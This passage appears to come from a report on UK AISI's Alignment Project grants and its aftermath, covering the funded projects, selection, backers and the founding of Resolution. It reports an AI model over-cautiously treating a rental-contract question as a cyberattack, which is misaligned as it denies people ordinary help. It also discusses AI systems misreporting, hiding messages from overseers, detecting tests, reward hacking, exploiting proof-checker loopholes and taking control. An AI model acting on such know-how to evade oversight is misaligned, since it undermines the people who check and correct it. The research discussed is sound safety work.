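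At best, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient on average. At worst, a hostile system claims that two thirds of the patients without the trait need treatment. This is consistent with the known total of 40%, so the doctor wrongly treats that whole group and loses 0.6. Even if an aligned system would achieve the best case, the doctor should use the system only if it has more than a 60% chance of being aligned.

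Fudenberg and Liang show that when few patients need treatment, the doctor can limit the damage by revealing only traits that pick out small groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and a trait picks out 1% of all patients, a hostile system can cause the doctor to make the wrong treatment decision for at most that 1%. This bound holds whatever the system's objective, but it also means that an aligned system can help only the same small group.

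*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about delegation. Trusting a system with every problem requires almost perfect alignment, but it can be rational to trust a misaligned system with particular kinds of problem.

These replies answer the objection best where the developer controls what a system can see or do, because such limits work even if the system's preferences are unknown or keep changing. They are weaker where the developer relies on rewards to make a system honest, since that works only if the system responds to the rewards as the theory assumes.

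## What was funded

Bergemann and Morris's grant was one of 60 that AISI announced in February 2026. For the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101 (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The successful projects came from eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

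### How AISI chose

Applicants had six weeks from the launch to send a short expression of interest. AISI staff then judged each one, and it had to meet all five criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver.

Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor from AISI on a full proposal. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

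| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Applications open | 30 July 2025 |
| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September |
| Shortlist | 17 September |
| Deadline for full proposals | 15 October |
| Funding decisions | 5–19 November |

The public announcement came on 19 February 2026, three months after the last of these dates.

The first stage removed about 87% of applications and the second about 41% of those left, so AISI's own researchers did most of the selecting. The timetable allowed them only a week after the deadline to judge several hundred proposals from fields as far apart as cryptography and psychology, which is very little time even if some arrived early. The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback. This seems a missed opportunity for a fund that wanted to bring new people into the subject, since a theorist who misunderstood the alignment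 problem would not have found out why their proposal failed.

AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, and it accepted research papers as a project's output. But the terms suit experiments better. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. Somebody running experiments can promise results by a set date more easily than somebody trying to prove a lower bound, who may have nothing to show for months. The default length was one year. Projects were supposed to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, and at AISI's webinar in August 2025, applicants objected that this left no time to recruit researchers.

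### From £15 million to £27 million

By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, to the original £15 million. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy also joined. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, in which former members of the AISI team announced their new organisation, calls the programme "the £30m Alignment Project", which is probably the official figure of "over £27 million" rounded up.

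If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, so the money added later nearly doubled the size of the round. OpenAI's contribution would fund about 12 projects.

### Six of the projects

UK AISI lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded, but does not give numbers for each. The table matches six of the projects with the nearest area of the agenda, though some could fit more than one area.

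| Project | Researchers | Nearest area of the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Probabilistic methods |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economic theory and game theory |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Learning theory |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy | Learning theory |
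| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Learning theory |
| Models' awareness of tests | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Benchmark design and evaluation |

**Scientist AI.** LawZero's system has two main parts. The first records where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it. The system would learn that a certain news site reported a factory's closure, rather than that the factory has closed. This is directly relevant to the problem, raised in the agenda, of evidence that only looks independent. Recording sources could reveal that the five reports in the earlier example were copies of one report. It would not help if the copying left no trace, or if five authors made the same mistake separately.

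The second part resembles a prover-verifier game. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception and hidden aims. Ordinary language is easier to read than raw numbers, but it can also carry hidden messages, so people may still miss some of what the components exchange.

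**Mechanism and information design.** Bergemann and Morris's project has two threads. The first models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. It goes beyond the paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris described above, in which the agents report and act only once. The second thread, which they call memory design, studies what becomes possible when the designer decides what an agent remembers. Such a theory could cover the earlier result about testing an agent and then erasing its memory.

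**Precision optimisation.** Silverstein and Ganguli, both at Stanford, want to predict which solution training will reach. Standard training behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which stops in whatever valley it enters. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps its energy and can climb out of a shallow valley. The ball also moves more slowly where the loss is low, so it spends more time there. If it explores widely enough, researchers can calculate in advance how likely the ball is to be in any region.

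Suppose two kinds of solution have equally low loss, one simple and misaligned, the other complicated and aligned. If the simple kind occupies nine times as much of the space of possible weights, training would end in a misaligned solution about nine times out of ten. A developer who knew this before training could change the loss and calculate how the odds would shift.

In a real network the odds could be far worse than nine to one. In singular learning theory, the volume of settings within a loss of $t$ of a solution shrinks roughly like $t^\lambda$. With the earlier coefficients of 10 for a simple solution and 100 for a complicated one, the ratio of the volumes at $t=0.01$ is

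$$\frac{0.01^{10}}{0.01^{100}}=10^{180},$$

ignoring constant factors. An optimiser that followed the known distribution would then find the simple solution practically every time. Predictability is still useful here, because it would warn the developer, but to get the aligned solution they would have to make the simple one score worse. The project will examine whether researchers can steer training in this way, towards complex aligned solutions and away from simple misaligned ones.

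The prediction also holds only once the ball has had time to explore. To speed up the exploration, the project will test a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the networks behind language models. An attention block compares words using a product of two matrices, and rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged. In frictionless motion, a symmetry like this can create a conserved quantity that restricts where the ball goes, much as angular momentum keeps a planet from falling into the sun. The project's title mentions "symmetry breaking", which suggests that the change is meant to remove the symmetry and, with it, the restriction.

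This project comes closest of the six to the agenda's question of whether training reaches the behaviour that theorems describe, but it concerns one learner minimising a fixed loss. In debate, each player's loss changes as the other learns, so knowing the distribution for one learner would not by itself show that two debaters reach an equilibrium.

**A Mathematical Model of Misalignment.** Van Roy, also at Stanford, plans a general model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Most of the theory in the agenda starts with an agent that is already misaligned. In unexploitable search it has a secret reward function, and in the work on mechanism design it has a bias. A theorist can then ask which rules would contain the agent, but not how likely training is to produce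 it or what its hidden aim would be. If Van Roy can use the model to answer those questions, even for simple learners, the answers could show which of the agenda's threats deserve the most attention.

**(Mis)aligned Preferences.** Duchi, Van Roy and Johari will study what data developers need for agents to reflect people's honest preferences. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Suppose 100 people each compare two answers, and 60 choose the first. It might be that 60 people firmly prefer the first and 40 firmly prefer the second, or it could be that nobody cares much and each person picks the first with probability 60%. Asking more people once won't distinguish these cases, but asking everyone twice would, because nobody would choose differently the second time in the first case, while about 48% would in the second.

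A developer might want to treat the two cases differently. In the first, a system that always gives the popular answer disappoints 40% of its users every time. In the second, it hardly matters which answer the system gives. Neither kind of data shows whether people chose the answer they would endorse after thinking about it, which may also be part of what "honest" means.

**Awareness of tests.** Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, who work at a German research institute, will study, mainly empirically, how well models can detect when they are being tested. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that the grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The project's measurements could matter to theorists too, because the results on hiding tests assume that an agent can't reliably tell a test from real work.

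### What happened to the questions about debate

None of the six projects aims to improve the theorem about prover-estimator debate. LawZero's comes closest, because it uses a prover-verifier design and relates to the agenda's question about Bayesian oversight. None of the projects addresses the questions that UK AISI worked out in most detail, such as how to reduce how much computation the estimator needs or how to bring back counterarguments. They also don't cover heuristic arguments, backdoors or limits on steganography.

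AISI may have funded work on these questions elsewhere in the round. The six projects are only a tenth of it, and AISI picked three of them for its announcement because they differed from one another. Still, none of the projects AISI used to illustrate the portfolio is on debate, which takes up much of the agenda.

The call for proposals partly explains this. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* invited projects on the two broad questions about preventing harmful actions, even if they addressed none of the listed problems. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser and Van Roy's model look like responses to that invitation. They bring in a method or question the applicants already had, rather than trying to fill an identified gap in the safety case.

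Funding work on one argument and funding a varied portfolio both have advantages. A better bound for the estimator improves one step of an argument that may fail elsewhere, whereas a new optimiser might help even if debate doesn't work. But AISI's original plan depended on specialists filling particular gaps, and a varied portfolio could produce much good research while leaving the argument almost as incomplete as before.

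### First results

A one-year project that began in early 2026 would finish in 2027, so most results are still to come. The paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris is the clearest theoretical result so far from the projects above. It gives the agenda's game-theory questions a common framework, although its strongest theorem requires the demanding assumptions described earlier.

The empirical paper *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Alignment midtraining is an intermediate stage in which developers train a model on material about how it should behave, before they train it to act as an assistant. The researchers used AI to help devise and run their experiments, under supervision, and to draft parts of the paper. If grant holders in mathematics use AI in the same way, they may produce more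 theory in a year than AISI expected when it wrote the grant terms.

### Money from AI companies

Four of the fund's backers (Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft) build AI systems or sell the computing power to run them, so they could have an interest in which research the fund supports. For instance, a project on test awareness might show that a company's safety tests are less reliable than it has claimed.

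OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published when the company joined, states that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. This is plausible because AISI had shortlisted applicants five months before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic and Amazon joined before anyone applied, so the timing is not evidence that their money had no influence on selection.

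UK AISI told applicants that in the second stage, when only the 101 shortlisted proposals remained, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could therefore have influenced which shortlisted projects received funding, but it could not have revived a proposal that AISI's researchers had rejected. UK AISI didn't specify in its guidance how much these scores counted or which funders scored applications.

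Some members of the advisory board also have ties to AI companies or a grant recipient. UK AISI says the board guides the fund's direction and research focus. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. Bengio's connection to a grant is more direct than anything known about the companies. But advising on research priorities is different from choosing grants, and UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. LawZero's ideas were also prominent enough that its grant needs no special explanation.

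DIGIT, a technology news site, raised a different objection. It called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its $7.5 million grant was less than 0.001 per cent of that. The comparison is a fair measure of generosity, though OpenAI also funds its own alignment research. It is not evidence about whether the selection was biased.

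OpenAI's stated reasons for funding the project fit the theoretical part of the agenda fairly well. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can do conceptual and theoretical work just as well. It also wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. These reasons suggest that OpenAI was not trying to steer the fund towards its own products.

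The available evidence suggests that the companies had an opportunity to influence some decisions, but there is no sign that they used it. A more likely problem, which no rule about selection panels can prevent, is that researchers hoping for another grant may hesitate to embarrass a backer.

### The second round

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government promised a second round that summer. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications were expected to reopen in the summer. By August, UK AISI had changed the notice to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

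The notice gives no reason. Money may have been short, or the first 60 projects may have been enough to manage. It may also be that the researchers who had run the fund had left, since the scheme relied on AISI staff who knew alignment well enough to judge and improve proposals from many fields.

AISI's other grants were not a close substitute for the Alignment Project. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Grants* described two schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000, less than half the Alignment Project's average grant, for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. AISI had already chosen the 20 projects for the other scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, and closed it.

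The missing round most affects people who came to alignment through the first one. A mathematician with a one-year grant may spend much of the year learning the subject, and will need new funding in early 2027, just as the work becomes productive. In many cases, the team that left would also have provided the expert support that AISI had offered grant holders.

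## How theorists responded

The first round drew 800-odd applications, the clearest sign that the agenda attracted interest. Irving (2025) wrote on Bluesky in November that about 100 of them were very promising, and appealed for another £13–17 million to fund them. But AISI doesn't seem to have published how many applicants were theorists, or how many were new to alignment, so the total is weak evidence of theorists' interest.

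### Early reactions

The fund's own advisers were the most enthusiastic. On The Alignment Project's website, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. If a filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000, a test on 300 random plans will find no misses about three times in four. But a system that keeps trying new plans has a 99% chance of getting one through within 5,000 attempts. A proof that the filter has no gaps would also cover untested plans.

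Shafi Goldwasser calls such guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI systems are an attractive target for attackers. Her work on backdoors illustrates this with a bank that could test its loan model indefinitely without finding a change hidden in it. Both statements come from people who had agreed to advise the fund, so they are more useful for understanding the case for the agenda than for judging how much support it has.

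Other theorists said little in public. In August 2025, Irving invited users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, to a conference on alignment. He thought they could help by verifying the software that safety depends on and formalising theorems about safety. The only reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?", which he answered with links to the agenda.

On the forum LessWrong, Irving's opening post about the agenda and his post on its cognitive science questions drew no comments. His earlier posts on prover-estimator debate and unexploitable search drew 19 and 16 comments. Readers may find it easier to argue with a specific claim than with a list of questions. An early post on another forum called the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad.

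AISI and the safety research non-profit FAR.AI held the invitation-only conference in London at the end of October. It brought together newcomers and experienced alignment researchers. Irving gave a keynote, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He estimated that researchers had spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. A newcomer with an unfamiliar tool might therefore find it easier to change alignment research than to change a mature field.

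One of his precedents was the PCP theorem, from the early 1990s. It showed that any proof of an NP statement can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. This changed how theorists thought about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Complexity theory also has less encouraging precedents, such as P versus NP, which has been open since 1971 despite enormous effort.

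Irving also described two extreme possibilities for alignment, borrowing the format from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which computational problems are hard. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so a defence has to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", training pulls a model towards one of several regions of behaviour, and a model that starts near a good region will move into it. According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, nobody knows which world is closer to the truth, and how developers train their models may help determine it.

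Lincoln's and Goldwasser's arguments are strongest in Adversaria. In Basinland, a developer who gets the behaviour roughly right can rely on further training to improve it, and a worst-case guarantee may not be worth the effort. Theory could still help there, mainly by explaining where the good regions are and how to reach them.

### Doubts about theory

Some people doubt that mathematics can do much for a problem as poorly specified as alignment. Tom Reed raised their objection with Irving in an interview for 80,000 Hours. A reader's comment on the keynote illustrates the objection, because it disputes what the goal of alignment should be, and no theorem can settle that. Irving had defined alignment as making AI systems do what humans want. The reader compared this to raising a child to obey its parents for life, and suggested aiming for a good relationship between people and AI systems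 instead.

Irving answered in the keynote that a theoretical tool often works for many choices of the details. A debate protocol, for instance, doesn't depend on who the judges are. This is a good reply for someone who wants accurate answers to hard questions, but it helps less with the reader's objection, which is about what people should want from AI systems.

At another FAR.AI event in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection to how companies train and deploy models (summarised in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). He thinks theory is most useful when it addresses something practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers a concrete solution, and accounts for computing costs and how hard the solution is to implement.

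Prover-estimator debate meets some of these conditions. It is a concrete protocol for supervising work that people can't easily check, and Guan and Hou were able to test whether training with it produces truthful models. It does badly on efficiency, because the theorem allows the estimator far more computation than is practical. The later protocol by Li and colleagues needs no estimator, which shows that theorists can make progress in addressing this criticism.

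Practitioners have also run experiments on debate, which began as a theoretical proposal in 2018. At the same workshop, Rory Greig, also of Google DeepMind, reported that debate can reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit judges' systematic biases.

Another reason for doubt is that machine learning researchers have made most of their progress by trying things and measuring what happened. Irving thinks this is why AI companies do hardly any theory, and he concedes that they might be right. He recalls disagreeing about it in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. By his account, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable.

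Irving was less confident, partly because of what he later saw with Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racism. After they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers were still free of racism, but it would readily write racist poems.

Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable ones should generalise better. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. This suggests that capable models can still misapply what they learned in training, but it is poor evidence that they will turn harmful, because the model was being too cautious.

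### What experiments can't yet show

Irving's main argument for theory is that no experiment so far has involved a generally superhuman system. Companies have improved capabilities by trial and error, but he thinks alignment is different because a misaligned model could take control before anyone can retrain it. When a model is merely weak, somebody eventually notices and the company can fix it. While developing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for example, the team sometimes produced a version that seemed superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person. They then changed the training and tried again.

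Irving supposes, for illustration, that each generation of models has a 20% chance of each kind of failure. Over five generations, a company would expect one disappointing model. If the chances are independent, it would have only about a 33% chance of avoiding an alignment failure in all five.

This shows that experiments may not be enough, but it doesn't show that theory can fill the gap. Theorists also have to guess what a superhuman system will be like, and if the guess is wrong, a correct theorem based on it may be useless. Resolution, which Irving later founded, accepts in its launch post that its theories and proofs will be "toy", and that an experiment can always add to the confidence a proof provides.

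The history of debate also favours combining theory and experiment. Experiments with people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the 2018 theorem had not, and theorists then designed protocols to deal with it. For future work, Irving proposes that theorists identify an obstacle that superhuman systems might face and experimenters design a small test that reproduces it.

Theory can also show that an approach won't work. Irving notes that three of the best-known results in complexity theory are obstacles to settling whether P equals NP. One of them, relativisation, shows that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others, so an argument that works equally well with every oracle can't settle the question. Researchers therefore knew not to spend time on a whole family of methods. Similarly, the lower bound by Li and colleagues shows that a much more efficient debate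 protocol can't treat human judgement as a black box.

Irving hopes that evidence of hardness would also help people decide whether to slow AI development down. In the keynote, he counted this as a way for the Alignment Project to succeed even if none of its projects found a solution. That seems optimistic, because hardness theorems usually concern the worst case, and practice can be much easier. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary loss landscape is intractable, yet training neural networks works, and theorists still struggle to explain why. A company under pressure to release a model could reasonably ask why a proof about a toy system should apply to its own. It would find an obstacle much harder to dismiss if researchers had proved it in theory and then reproduced it in a trained model.

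### From AISI to Resolution

In *Reflections on AISI* (May 2026), Irving announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a non-profit research organisation and keep advising AISI. When he joined, he had thought that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He now calls that "a bad take", because companies pursue only a narrow range of strategies and independent researchers could try the others.

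In June, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI founded Sequent with four people from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend had launched a software verification company called Sequent about a month before them.

Coefficient Giving then awarded the organisation $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. The Alignment Project's whole first round came to about $36 million, at the exchange rate Transformer used when the fund launched, and was split among 60 projects. The unconditional part of the new grant is three times as large and, apart from a small budget for outside grants,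 goes to one organisation.

Irving doesn't think any single approach is likely to succeed, so Resolution will start with about six, including scalable oversight, learning theory and complexity theory. If six approaches each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 47%. The teams could also help each other. For example, learning theorists could help work out which equilibria training can reach in a debate. But the teams will share software and AI models, and a hidden flaw in those could affect all the approaches at once.

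Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they might find only obstacles, which are easier to speak out about from outside. Jack Clark welcomed the organisation for this reason in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose methods Resolution considers too reactive. He thinks the industry can manage the failures of today's models, but developers need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building their own successors.

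### Recruiting people or using machines

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the Alignment Team had bet on field building, which meant bringing in specialists from other subjects, and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution still wants outstanding theorists, but it plans to spend heavily on AI models that would expand conjectures, prove them or look for counterexamples, while people decide what is worth proving. It does not plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may reduce their opportunities.

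Time is one reason for the change. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, recorded in June 2026, Irving said superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. A mathematician who spent the first of those years learning about alignment would have little time left to contribute.

He also expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental work. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for each valid one without asking a person, whereas somebody usually has to interpret an alignment experiment. In its launch post, Resolution cited AI's refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as a sign that models had become good enough.

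Much stronger evidence followed five months later. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have similar formulas. For a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table of ordinary numbers quickly, but the proofs show that no method can calculate its permanent with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Both proofs have Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote the work on the factoring game, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

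Progress of this kind weakens the original case for recruiting theorists. The Alignment Team looked for problems self-contained enough for a specialist to solve without any view about AI risk, and such problems are also ideal for an AI model. The question of whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate takes exponential time to construct is almost ready to give to a model, and a serious attempt would probably cost far less than the average grant of £450,000.

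But VP ≠ VNP had been a precise statement for more than forty years before anyone proved it, and many of the agenda's questions are not yet precise. UK AISI asks for a *natural* class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. A model could come up with a class as contrived as the existing example and Lean would accept the proof, but somebody would still have to decide whether the class was natural. A proof checker also can't determine whether a method elicits bad contexts in a "nontrivial" way.

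AI-written proofs therefore make people who can pose problems well more valuable relative to people who can solve them. Under the original plan, AISI supplied most of the definitions, and a specialist could work on one isolated question. A newcomer who has to choose the definitions needs to understand alignment as a whole, which takes longer to learn.

Access to the models is another difficulty. The VP ≠ VNP proofs came from the companies that Resolution wants to stay independent of. Resolution expects some of the strongest models to remain unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security. This is one of its reasons for building a large organisation, which can afford better security than several small ones.

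### Choosing what to prove

Resolution suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. Irving once described the correct definition on Bluesky as the one that makes the most lemmas true on the way to the result you care about. A model could help by trying hundreds of definitions and checking which lemmas hold under each.

In alignment, though, a definition also has to match what people worry about. The June 2025 definition of stability led to an error in the theorem about prover-estimator debate, which an attempt to write the proof in Lean would have exposed. The definition also ruled out every argument with an indispensable step. Barnes noticed this second problem, which no proof checker would have flagged, because she knew what real arguments are like.

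Even proof checking has weak points. In October 2025, Irving posted a few lines of Lean that proved a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The proof used an optional shortcut that trusts Lean's compiler. Users can forbid this shortcut, but rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding such loopholes.

Irving, Pfau and two AISI colleagues had described a larger problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a month before Resolution's launch. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what the theorem implies about a real model and combining many results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe.

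The paper is mainly about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. On these tasks, even AI agents with no hidden aims will make mistakes that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save an evaluation in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Most sciences eventually correct errors of judgement. Many physicists believed light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because a company that trusts an overly optimistic assessment could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

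Proving more theorems would not remove this risk. Suppose a model proves 500 correct theorems about debate, all of which assume that training reaches an equilibrium. If that assumption is false, 500 theorems are no better than one, but someone who sees only a long list of verified results may become overconfident.

The paper considers two ways of training agents to do fuzzy tasks well. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but this is hard to confirm without being able to judge the harder tasks. The other is scalable oversight, one of the things Resolution wants to use automation to develop. In the meantime, Resolution plans to rely on the judgement of experienced researchers and collect data on how they exercise it so that models can learn from them. Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

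Researchers could at least measure how good models are at this kind of judgement. The paper suggests giving agents the working records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and comparing what they do next with what people did. Prover-estimator debate would make a good test. A model that had never seen the July 2026 revision could try to find the error in the original theorem and repair the definition of stability. It would be easy to check whether the model found the error, but theorists would have to judge whether its new definition was good.
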